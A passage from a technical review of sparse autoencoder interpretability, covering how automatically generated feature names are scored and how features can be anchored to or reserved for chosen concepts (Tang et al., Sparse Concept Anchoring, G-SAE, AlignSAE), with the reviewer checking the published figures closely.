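Heap and colleagues asked whether a high score indicates that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. An automated pipeline then described and scored 100 features from each SAE.

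For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector in the trained model with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell to near chance, so the pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

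The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "papers" or "small", and a judge can easily predict when it fires. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, which the average score doesn't show. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some still had accurate descriptions, while features of the random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens.

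Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions and scored 200 features from each:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stayed at their random starting values.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stayed random, so the SAE could learn only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

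The soft-frozen SAEs had an average naming score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well on a test of causal editing, such as changing the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language.

This is strong evidence that the scores can't show whether an SAE has found the right directions, but calling the best baseline "random" understates how much it had learned. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen features could still learn a lot. The encoder could also learn when each feature should fire. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. They describe their results as a criticism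 of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Can descriptions replace the activations?

If descriptions captured everything important about the features, a language model could use them to predict the activations, and the original network could run the rest of its computation on those predictions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time.

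Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3 8B each feature's description and a passage, and had it rate from zero to ten how strongly the feature should fire on the last token. They rescaled the ratings so that each feature fired about as often and as strongly as it really does. They then put these predicted activations into the model the features came from and measured how well that model predicted the next token.

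With all of the features replaced, the model did about as well as it did with the layer's output set to zero. Replacing only some of the features didn't help much, and replacing a random selection was worse than setting the same share to zero. An SAE gave similar results.

The main difficulty is that almost all features are inactive on any given token. A judge that recognised 99% of inactive features would still predict about 320 false activations, compared with 32 real ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the judge recognised only about 80%, which implies more than 6,500 false activations. If it also recognised 80% of active features, its balanced accuracy would be 0.8, but only 26 of its predicted activations would be correct, fewer than one in 200.

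This test is much harder than most uses of a name require. Someone who wants to know what one feature responds to doesn't need to predict the other 32,767. A larger judge might also do better than an 8-billion-parameter model. Still, the experiment shows a weakness that balanced tests miss. To produce only one false activation for every real one, a judge would have to label about 99.9% of inactive cases correctly, and one-sentence descriptions rarely contain enough detail for that. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that it has to describe how they differ.

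### The case for naming afterwards

Despite these problems, post-hoc naming has an advantage over anchoring because nobody needs to know in advance what to look for. The explainer can describe any feature that fires often enough to provide examples, including one for a concept that nobody would have put on a list. With Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, people can recognise a feature's pattern even before they have words for it.

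Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes finding a concept for a given feature from finding features for a given concept, which usually involves labelled data. Baker considers starting from the concept more important for removing particular content from a model. Starting from the features makes more sense for an open-ended search through a model whose concepts are unknown.

A name given after training is also easy to correct. If new examples show that "French recipes" is too narrow, a researcher can change the name to "French" without retraining the SAE. Correcting an anchor that has shaped the dictionary may require retraining the SAE.

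Other people can also check a feature's name. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that shows examples for each feature and lets users enter their own text to see whether the feature activates. Chen could find the flaw in the fuzzing tests because Neuronpedia had published the examples and the judges' answers. Researchers still disagree about how to define or measure whether a feature has a single meaning, as Filus and Pokuciński (2026) note in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. Their score, which needs no names or labels, measures whether the inputs that activate a feature also tend to activate the same other features.

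However, researchers can only discover features that the dictionary contains. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Someone looking for a rare concept may therefore find no feature for it in the finished dictionary.

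## How can a few anchors be built into dictionary training?

Someone with labelled examples of a concept can use them in three ways during training to get a feature for it. They can initialise a feature in a direction estimated from the examples, penalise movement away from that direction, or push the examples' codes towards a chosen target.

### Starting points, penalties and labelled codes

The simplest way to anchor a feature is to choose its starting direction. In the miniature dictionary, a researcher could set feature 1 to the average direction of the French examples, (1, 0), before training. This doesn't change the loss, so all six orders of the features remain equally good. But training moves in small steps and tends to settle near where it began, so French would probably end up at position 1. The feature could still drift far from its start, because nothing holds it there. In Liu's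 experiments, dictionaries kept changing long after the reconstruction error had levelled off.

A penalty acts throughout training. Tang and colleagues tie the first $k$ features to anchor directions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ of length one by adding this term to the loss:

$$\lambda_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( \|w_i - a_i\|^2 + \|d_i - a_i\|^2 \right).$$

Here $w_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder weights and decoder direction of feature $i$, and $\lambda_a$ is the anchor weight. Once the researcher has computed the anchor directions, training no longer requires the labels. The penalty therefore controls a feature's direction but does not directly control when the feature activates.

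In the absorption example, the word "sand" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). Suppose an SAE uses TopK with $k = 1$, feature 1 has exactly the direction of the anchor for "starts with S", (1, 0), and feature 2 has the direction (0.71, 0.71).

| Word | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Feature that fires | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sand" | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | (1, 0) |
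| "short" | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | (1, 1) |

Both reconstructions are perfect and the anchor penalty is zero, yet the anchored feature never fires on "short". The anchor penalty has more effect in the earlier version of this example, which uses an L1 penalty. There, the S feature had to have encoder weights of (1, −1) to avoid firing on "short", and those weights are a squared distance of 1 from the anchor.

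The third device is an added loss on the codes of labelled examples. For instance, the loss could fall as feature 1 becomes more active on examples labelled "starts with S". If "short" is one of those examples, the loss penalises feature 1 for being inactive on it. This requires labels during training, and it doesn't directly constrain feature 1 on unlabelled examples. AlignSAE and G-SAE use many more labels to supervise features reserved for chosen concepts.

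### When is a weak anchor enough?

Suppose dictionary A has the anchored concept in the intended place and dictionary B does not. Write $L$ for a dictionary's loss without the anchor and $P$ for its anchor penalty before weighting. Dictionary A has the lower total loss when

$$\lambda_a (P_B - P_A) > L_A - L_B.$$

If A and B are equally good without the anchor, as the six orders of the miniature dictionary are, the right-hand side is zero and any positive weight on the anchor favours A. If reconstruction or sparsity favours B, the anchor has to be strong enough to make up the difference.

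The earlier example of blue and square can produce either situation. If someone anchors feature 1 to blue, the correct dictionary has no anchor penalty. The rotated dictionary, whose directions are diagonals, puts that feature 45° from the anchor. Its penalty is 0.59 each for the encoder and decoder, or 1.17 in total. The table assumes that 60% of the examples are both blue and square and that the L1 penalty has a weight of 0.2.

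| Sparsity rule | Anchor weight | Loss of correct dictionary | Loss of rotated dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.012 |
| L1 penalty | 0 | 0.320 | 0.283 |
| L1 penalty | 0.01 | 0.320 | 0.295 |
| L1 penalty | 0.1 | 0.320 | 0.400 |

Under TopK, the competing dictionaries have equal training loss without anchors, and an anchor weight of 0.01 is enough to give the correct one the lower loss. Under the L1 penalty, the weight has to exceed about 0.03.

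Training may not reach the dictionary with the lowest total loss. If it has already placed the French feature at position 2, moving that feature to position 1 means passing through dictionaries that reconstruct badly, and a weak penalty won't outweigh the added reconstruction loss. A weak anchor is therefore more likely to work if it is applied from the start of training, ideally with an initial dictionary that matches it.

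The strength an anchor needs also depends on how common the concept is, because the reconstruction error is an average over all tokens and the anchor penalty is not. Suppose French words have the activation (2, 0), but an unrepresentative set of examples gives an anchor 30° away from it. Let feature 1 have equal encoder weights and decoder direction, both of length one, at an angle $\theta$ from the true direction. If a share $p$ of the tokens are French and no other feature fires on them, the part of the loss that depends on $\theta$ is

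$$4p \sin^2\theta + 4\lambda_a \left(1 - \cos(30^\circ - \theta)\right).$$

With an anchor weight of 0.01, the best angle is 1.4° when 10% of the tokens are French, 10° when 1% are, and 25.5° when 0.1% are. So the data correct a bad anchor almost completely for a common concept but hardly at all for a rare one. This is a problem because rare concepts are the ones an ordinary SAE is most likely to miss.

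*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a case of tie-breaking outside SAEs. Its model learned from relations between objects plus a few absolute labels, or anchors. (By analogy, knowing which switches are in the same position doesn't reveal which are on, but labelling one switch can settle all of them.) Reversing a few anchors changed the model's accuracy on indirectly supervised cases, measured against the original labels, from 1.0 to 0.0 across three training runs, so the anchors determined everything the relations left open, even when the anchors were wrong.

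The effect spread only when the model used shared representations for the absolute judgements and the comparisons. A matched model with separate representations fitted some local tasks but didn't show this spread. SAE features are related only through overlapping directions and concepts that occur together, so anchoring a few of them may settle much less about the others.

### Feature anchoring on artificial data

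Tang and colleagues call their penalty feature anchoring. They first tested it on their artificial benchmark, which has 1,000 true directions in 768 dimensions. Each direction was present in 1% of the examples, independently of the others, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. Tang and colleagues counted a direction as recovered if its similarity to some feature's encoder weights exceeded 0.95. For the anchored SAEs, they scored only the directions they had not anchored.

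The table includes two methods related to TopK. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch, so some examples can use more features than others. Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the input at several levels of sparsity. "Average match" is the similarity between each true direction and its closest feature, averaged over all true directions.

| SAE type | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors | Average match without anchors | Average match with anchors |
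| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.90% | 87.63% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.80% | 89.38% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.70% | 87.32% | 0.982 | 0.985 |

The percentages imply 30 anchors. For TopK, 84.90% is 849 of 1,000 directions, and 87.63% is 850 of the remaining 970. At the rate it achieved without anchors, the SAE would have recovered about 824 of those 970, so anchoring 30 directions was associated with recovering about 26 more of the others. This is evidence that anchors can help free features, but the effect is small, and the results don't show how much recovery varies between random seeds. Gains were below 1.5 percentage points for transcoders and for crosscoders, which combine activations from several sources.

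The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered nothing, with or without anchoring. Anchoring acts as a tie-breaker, so it is of little use when training doesn't come close to the correct dictionary.

Further tests varied how often each direction was present. When each was present in 0.5% of examples, anchors raised the share of directions that TopK recovered from 82.2% to 84.3%. At 10%, TopK recovered 98.8% without anchors and 98.4% with them. The largest gain was for JumpReLU at 0.5%, from 11.8% to 74.8%, but its average match rose only from 0.89 to 0.97. Many directions probably moved from just below the 0.95 threshold for recovery to just above it.

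One appendix experiment appears to show a much larger benefit. Tang and colleagues anchored 100 directions in ReLU SAEs, with an anchor weight of 0.1, and varied the total number of true directions. With 1,000 directions, recovery rose from 0% to 85.5%, although it was 0% for the same type of SAE in the main results. But the average match was only 0.292. If 85.5% of the directions had passed a threshold of 0.95, the average would have been at least 0.81, so if both figures are correct, this experiment must have used a much lower threshold.

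The percentages here are also consistent with counting all the directions, including the anchored ones. With 1,400 directions, for instance, the reported 8.57% is 120 directions, and 100 of those could be the anchors. With 1,000 directions, the average match rose from 0.254 to 0.292, less than the roughly 0.33 it would have reached if the 100 anchored directions had matched perfectly and the other 900 had stayed the same. The whole improvement could therefore come from the features that Tang and colleagues had tied to the answers.

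### Feature anchoring on images

Tang and colleagues tested anchoring on real activations, whose true directions are unknown, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images into vectors, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They averaged the vectors of all the training images in each class and used the resulting 1,000 directions in place of the true ones. They then anchored 30 features to 30 of these directions, with a weight of 1. Each direction was computed from roughly 1,300 labelled images, so even this small number of anchors required many labels.

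| SAE type | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors | Average match without anchors | Average match with anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0% | 24.13% | 0.517 | 0.851 |
| BatchTopK | 0% | 24.13% | 0.508 | 0.847 |
| Matryoshka | 0% | 24.45% | 0.683 | 0.858 |

If the score includes the 30 anchored classes, they directly account for at most 3 of the 24 percentage points. The rest looks like a much larger improvement in the free features than on the artificial data.

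Another possible explanation is that an anchor for one class can count as a match for another class with a similar average, because the score compares each class average with its closest match among all 16,384 features, including the anchored ones. This could happen often if image vectors share a large component, since Tang and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the overall average. For example, if two class averages share a component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 0.2, perpendicular to the shared one and to the other's, their cosine is 1/1.04, or about 0.96. An anchor for one dog breed would then make another breed count as recovered, even if the SAE had learned nothing for the second breed.

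The scores are at least consistent with this. Without anchors, the average match ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 depending on the type of SAE. With anchors, all three types had almost the same average match and recovery, as one would expect if the anchors were producing most of the score. Comparing the 1,000 class averages with the 30 anchor vectors, without training an SAE, would show how much the anchors contribute. The artificial data don't have this problem, because no two true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.1.

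Tang and colleagues also show images that activate individual features. With anchoring, one feature responds to African grey parrots, another to American black bears and another to digital clocks. Without it, one responds to various boxes, including dishwashers and filing cabinets, and another to various screens. The parrots, bears and clocks are all ImageNet classes, so these features might be the anchored ones. If so, they show that the penalty can tie a feature to a chosen class, but not that it makes features without anchors clearer.

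### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, used the third device, pulling the codes of labelled examples towards a chosen place. Their network is a small autoencoder that turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a code of four numbers, scales the code to length one, and reconstructs the colour. Unlike an SAE's code, this one isn't sparse. A more basic difference is that an SAE describes the activations of an existing model, while Fraser and Wielopolski shaped the network's own representation as it formed.

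The goal was to place red at (1, 0, 0, 0), so that anyone could later remove it without having to find it first. Training can use five losses in addition to the reconstruction error. In these losses, $z$ is a code and $v$ is the chosen direction.

| Loss | Formula | Examples it acts on | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor | $1 - z \cdot v$ | Labelled | Pulls codes towards $v$ |
| Subspace | Sum of $z_i^2$ outside the chosen dimensions | Labelled | Pulls codes into those dimensions |
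| Separation | Average of $(z \cdot z')^{100}$ over pairs | All | Spreads out nearly identical codes |
| Anti-anchor | $\max(0, z \cdot v)$ | All | Pushes codes away from a direction |
| Anti-subspace | Sum of $z_i^2$ inside the chosen dimensions | All | Clears those dimensions |

Because of the exponent of 100, the separation loss mostly penalizes pairs of codes that are nearly parallel. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 to the average, while a pair at 0.9 contributes almost nothing.

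The labels were deliberately sparse and noisy. Pure red received the label "red" 8% of the time, and the probability fell steeply for other colours. An orange with half as much green as red received it 0.8% of the time. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples carried the label, or about 0.09%.

This percentage makes the task look harder than it was. The training data had only 512 distinct colours, so each appeared about 188 times, and pure red alone would have received about 15 labels. Concepts in language have far more varied examples, and Fraser and Wielopolski expect that they may need a larger labelled share.

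They trained 60 networks from different random seeds, and red ended up in the intended place in all of them. They then tried to remove it in two ways. Suppression subtracts the component along the red direction from the code while the network runs, and can be switched off. Deletion permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first dimension. The table gives the increase in reconstruction error for the selected networks.

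| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Deletion, anchor only | Suppression, with repulsion | Deletion, with repulsion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, reconstructing pure red as medium grey gives an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour gives 0.33 on average. Both methods therefore removed about as much of red as could be expected.

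### An anchored place is not a reserved one

With the anchor alone, deleting red damaged cyan as badly as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had placed it at the other end of the same dimension. The anchor loss acted only on samples labelled red, so it did nothing to keep cyan out of that dimension. Suppression spared cyan because, in the form given in Fraser and Wielopolski's appendix, it changes only codes that point towards red. Someone who had tested suppression alone could easily have concluded that the first dimension contained only red.

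Fraser and Wielopolski reserved the first dimension for red by adding the anti-subspace loss and an anti-anchor loss for the direction opposite red. Both losses applied to every sample, so they needed no extra labels. They cleared the dimension early in training, and the anchor loss later pulled red into it. Deleting that dimension then removed red and left cyan intact.

Besides the repulsion terms, the new network had five dimensions instead of four, and two hidden layers of ten units in the encoder and decoder instead of one layer of 16. The extra dimension may matter a good deal. Four numbers scaled to length one can vary in three independent ways, as many as a colour can. Clearing one of the four dimensions would leave the other colours only two ways to vary, so reserving a dimension leaves less room for everything else unless the network is larger.

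The results in the table are also better than those of a typical run. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to that colour, as an $R^2$ where 1 is perfect. Across the 60 runs, this averaged 0.95 for suppression without repulsion, with a standard deviation of 0.02, but 0.86 for deletion with repulsion, with a standard deviation of 0.15. From each set, they excluded any run that another run beat on every criterion, then picked the most selective of the rest. The chosen runs scored 0.99 and 0.98 respectively. Training placed red reliably but was less reliable at giving it exclusive use of a dimension.

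Training also needed careful supervision. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed loss weights that worked, so they varied the weights over the 1,500 training steps and tuned these schedules by watching how the codes moved. Tuning by hand is feasible with four or five dimensions, but much harder with thousands.

Some concepts need more than one direction, such as hue, which is circular. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski used the subspace loss to confine vivid colours to two dimensions. Deleting both dimensions raised the error by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple but left black, grey and white unaffected. An anchored SAE could similarly reserve a pair of features, though Tang and colleagues' penalty ties each feature to a single direction.

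An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so cyan could not share red's feature in quite the way it did here. But other concepts could still share a feature. If the activations for Spanish words partly overlap with the French anchor, those words can activate the French feature, and Tang and colleagues' penalty has no repulsion term to prevent it. Removing that feature to suppress French may then damage Spanish too.

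### From colours to transformers

z0u, in *SCA2*, the project page for the follow-up work, describes a plan to extend the method to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. (z0u is the GitHub account that also hosts the code for the colour autoencoder.) The first stage uses a small transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". With red anchored, its accuracy stayed within 0.02 of that of unanchored models.

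Placing red was harder than in the autoencoder because each label covered a whole equation without identifying the red part. Pulling every position towards the anchor aligned even the plus sign with red, and pulled other colours towards it too. The researchers reduced the first problem by concentrating the pull on the positions already closest to the anchor, and the second by adding repulsion. Anyone who computes an SAE anchor from labelled passages will face the same difficulty, since most tokens in a passage about a concept don't express that concept.

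z0u argues that searching a finished model can never rule out that some copies of a concept have been missed, whereas an anchored concept is in a known place. The colour experiments support this for one simple network, in which deletion left red no better than a random colour. But an anchor only draws labelled examples towards a place. It doesn't guarantee that the model keeps no second copy elsewhere, and a transformer has many more layers and positions in which to keep one. Testing this requires suppression and deletion in transformers, which the first results don't include.

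The next steps in the plan are to anchor an operation such as addition, then to anchor concepts in small language models and fine-tuned larger ones, with sycophancy as the leading candidate. All of this requires training or retraining the model itself. Tang and colleagues' penalty can be added to an SAE for any finished model whose activations are available. However, their published tests use artificial data and image vectors, and none of the tests anchors a concept in a language model.

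## What do fully labelled, reserved features achieve?

Several research groups have tied features to chosen concepts in language models using labels on every training example instead of a few. They set aside one feature for each concept (a reserved slot) and use the labels to train it. A few anchors are unlikely to do better than thousands of correct labels for the same concept, so these results are a useful reference point.

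### G-SAE: a label on every token

The approach began with *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), which added a single trained module to an otherwise unchanged language model to detect and steer concepts such as toxicity. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) developed it into guided SAEs, or G-SAE. Its main dictionaries, for Llama 3 8B, have 24,576 features, of which 2,048 can be active on a token. A sigmoid function maps each activation to a value between 0 and 1, so it can be compared with a label of 1 (concept present) or 0 (concept absent).

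For a reserved feature with activation $f$ and a token with label $y$, the conditioning loss is

$$-\left[\, y \log f + (1-y)\log(1-f) \,\right].$$

An activation of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a token that has the concept and 2.30 on one that doesn't. Training adds the average of this loss over the reserved features to the reconstruction error. Unlike Tang and colleagues' anchor penalty, this loss directly affects when a feature fires.

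The labels came from three data sets. One marks texts as toxic or not, another pairs lines of Shakespeare with modern versions, and the third marks 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers, word by word. When only a whole text has a label, every token in it inherits that label, so harmless words in a toxic sentence are labelled toxic. Härle and colleagues expect these errors to average out over many tokens. Even the version of their method that needs the least training, which fine-tunes an existing SAE, uses a few million tokens, all of them labelled.

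### Measuring whether one feature holds a concept

To compare dictionaries, Härle and colleagues devised a monosemanticity score with three parts:

- Capacity, $a_0$, is the accuracy with which the best single feature separates examples with the concept from examples without it.
- The local score is $2(a_0 - a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the accuracy of the best remaining feature after that one is removed. It is high if no other feature can do the job.
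- The global score is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from letting a classifier use more features. It is high if extra features add little.

The overall score is the capacity, $a_0$, times the average of the local and global scores. A public SAE for Llama 3 had a capacity of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79, which gives about 0.34. A perfect feature would score 1. If no feature carries any information about the concept, the overall score is still 0.25, because capacity is 0.5, the local score is 0 and the global score is 1, since extra features add nothing. A score of 0.27 is therefore only 0.02 above the score for features with no information.

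The table compares G-SAE with an ordinary SAE trained on the same data. The figures for the best remaining feature are calculated from the published local scores.

| Concept | Best feature, ordinary SAE | Reserved feature, G-SAE | Best remaining feature, G-SAE | Overall score, ordinary SAE | Overall score, G-SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
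| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information (average of 24) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

For each of the 26 concepts, the most informative feature was the one reserved for it. The ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of one reserved feature, and more than 750 for some concepts, such as usernames. The private-information features did not activate on words that had none of the 24 labels, although features for related labels, such as given names and last names, activated weakly on each other's words.

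However, the best remaining feature in each G-SAE is about as accurate as the best feature in the ordinary SAE. The labels seem to have added a good detector without removing the concept from the other features. In Härle and colleagues' examples, the second-best toxicity feature fires on swear words, and the third-best feature for Shakespearean style fires on "shall". Switching off the reserved toxicity feature would still leave a good deal of information about toxicity in the code.

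The ordinary SAE was also a fairly weak baseline, since it was trained only on these small data sets. The public SAE, trained on 8.5 billion tokens without labels, already had a feature that identified toxic text with an accuracy of 0.79, slightly better than the reserved feature in the table. For private information, its best features had an average accuracy of only 0.64, so reserved features could add much more there.

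### Steering and reconstruction in G-SAE

Härle and colleagues steer the language model by adding the reserved feature's decoder direction to the model's activations or subtracting it. They score the resulting text by averaging a measure of the concept with a measure of language quality. G-SAE scored 0.98 for reducing toxicity, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary SAE and 0.89 for the unsteered model. It scored 0.72 for adding Shakespearean style and 0.53 for protecting private information, compared with 0.64 and 0.47 for the ordinary SAE. These gains are smaller than the gains in detection. A rival method that computes a steering direction from only 20 samples scored 0.66 for Shakespearean style, so most of G-SAE's labels brought a fairly modest improvement in steering.

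The harm to the rest of the dictionary is easiest to see when G-SAE fine-tunes the public SAE. The prediction score below is 1 if the language model predicts text as well from the reconstructed activations as from the original ones, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations removed.

| Concept | Accuracy of best feature before | Accuracy after | Prediction score before | Prediction score after |
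| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.991 | 0.976 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Private information | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.991 | 0.897 |

(The main text presents the "before" figures as the result of using labels throughout pretraining, but the appendix gives identical figures for the public SAE before it had seen any labels.)

Härle and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning doesn't compromise the SAE's general abilities is roughly true for a single concept, but with 24 concepts the share of predictive performance lost rises from about 1% to 10%. Stopping after 25 epochs instead of 100 halves that loss and still gives an accuracy of 0.74. The labels may not cause all of the damage, because fine-tuning on a narrow data set could harm the reconstruction even without them. A control run with the same texts and no labels would separate the two effects.

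### AlignSAE: learn a dictionary first, then bind the slots

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary SAE without labels for 100 epochs, then train it for another 500 epochs with labels that bind each concept to its slot. *CASL* (2026), which works on image generators, also trains an SAE without labels first, then learns a linear mapping that aligns selected features with concepts.

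Yang and colleagues created 1,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorise these facts and answer questions about them, then froze it. The six concepts to detect were the attributes the questions were about. The researchers used two question templates per attribute, such as "Where did … go to college?", which gave 12,000 labelled questions, or 2,000 per concept. The SAE had six reserved slots and 10,000 free features.

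The second stage adds three losses to the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms. The binding loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}},$$

where $s_r$ is the activation of slot $r$ and $c$ is the correct attribute. A decorrelation loss adds up the squared covariances between every slot and every free feature, to keep information about the concepts out of the free features. A value loss asks a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the activation of the correct slot.

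The binding loss depends only on the differences between slot activations. The loss is 0.22 if the correct slot has an activation of 3 and the others 0, and also if the correct slot has 5 and the others 2, even though all six slots are active in the second case. The loss therefore doesn't train slots to stay inactive on text unrelated to the six attributes. G-SAE's conditioning loss can do this because it trains each feature separately.

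### Binding and swapping in GPT-2

Yang and colleagues measure binding by how often the correct slot is the most active of the six, so guessing would give 0.167. At the input to GPT-2's layers (layer 0), binding was only 0.238. At layer 6, in the middle of the network, it was 1.00 on held-out questions with familiar templates and 0.912 on those with new templates, such as "What is …'s alma mater?" The new templates asked about the same people, and every question concerned one of the six attributes. The test therefore shows that the slots can distinguish six kinds of question despite some rewording, but not that the university slot would fire on an ordinary news story about a university or stay inactive on one about football.

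The causal test is more demanding. Yang and colleagues prompt GPT-2 for one attribute of a person, such as birth date, and add the decoder direction of the slot for another, such as university. The swap succeeds only if GPT-2 outputs the correct university for that person. At layer 6, 54% of swaps succeeded at strength 1, about 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. Three-quarters of the failures at strength 2 were answers of the right kind, such as the wrong university.

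The abstract and several passages in the text give a higher success rate, 94.8%, but the results tables give 84.7%. The comparison of strengths also rounds to 84.7%, and the error analysis counts 154 failures in 1,000 swaps, a success rate of 84.6%. No table supports 94.8%, so 84.7% is the figure to use.

Each of the three added losses seems to matter, though not always in the expected way. The table shows swap success at whichever strength worked best.

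| Losses in the second stage | Binding on new templates | Swap success | Best strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding loss | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation loss | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No value loss | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Without the decorrelation loss, the slots could still recognise most questions but had almost no control over the answers. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage into the free features. A feature's name can therefore accurately describe the inputs that activate it without describing its effect on the output.

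The result without the value loss is harder to explain. Binding fell to chance even though the binding loss, which trains the slots for exactly what the binding score measures, was still there. G-SAE has no value loss either, yet all its concepts ended up in the right place. The value loss also doesn't work very well as the "sufficiency guarantee" Yang and colleagues call it, since its final value of 3.41 corresponds to a typical probability of only about 3% for the correct first token. Repeating the ablation with several random seeds would show whether the collapse is a general effect or one failed run.

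Yang and colleagues also report that each concept occupies about one feature in AlignSAE, compared with hundreds or thousands in an ordinary SAE. Their AlignSAE count includes only the six slots, so it can't exceed six, and it doesn't measure whether the concept is also present among the free features.

### What does the unsupervised stage contribute?

Yang and colleagues also trained a version with labels from the start.

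| Measure | With the unsupervised stage | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding on held-out questions | 0.954 | 0.970 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sparsity loss | 0.021 | 0.268 |
| Covariance among free features | 4.8 | 157.8 |

The slots bound just as well without the unsupervised first stage, but the free features became much more active and largely redundant. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the total loss was also 80% higher without it. However, combining their separate losses with the published weights gives totals of about 1.81 with the first stage and 1.77 without it. The case for the first stage therefore depends on the quality of the free features.

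### Harder versions of the task

In the first of two further experiments with AlignSAE, GPT-2 answered two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The 4,000 training questions covered 20 relations and had a label for each step, which gave about 400 labels per relation. Binding was perfect at both steps, but only 7.9% of swaps succeeded, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues think that changing one position in one layer can't redirect a computation that draws on many positions.

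The second experiment used 91 relations from FB15K, a database of general facts, with up to 90 entities per relation. The correct slot was the most active 98.7% of the time in training and 75.7% of the time on new templates or people. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Two relations, with only four and six entities, bound noticeably worse than the rest.

All these experiments used GPT-2 and questions built from templates. Yang and colleagues tried more natural questions written by another language model but left them out of the main tests because GPT-2 often couldn't answer them.

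### Which concepts does an ordinary SAE lack?

Reserving slots makes most sense for concepts that an unsupervised dictionary would miss. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) estimated how many such concepts there are. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the image model CLIP, using ImageNet photographs. An automatic tool then gave each feature the best-fitting name from a list of concepts, and they counted the names that no feature received.

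| List of concepts | Length of list | Concepts without a feature | Share missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broden (objects and visual attributes) | 1,197 | 44 | 4% |
| VLG-CBM (related to ImageNet) | 4,729 | 1,284 | 27% |
| DECIDER (related to ImageNet) | 7,827 | 3,494 | 45% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 1,143 | 38% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 14,404 | 72% |

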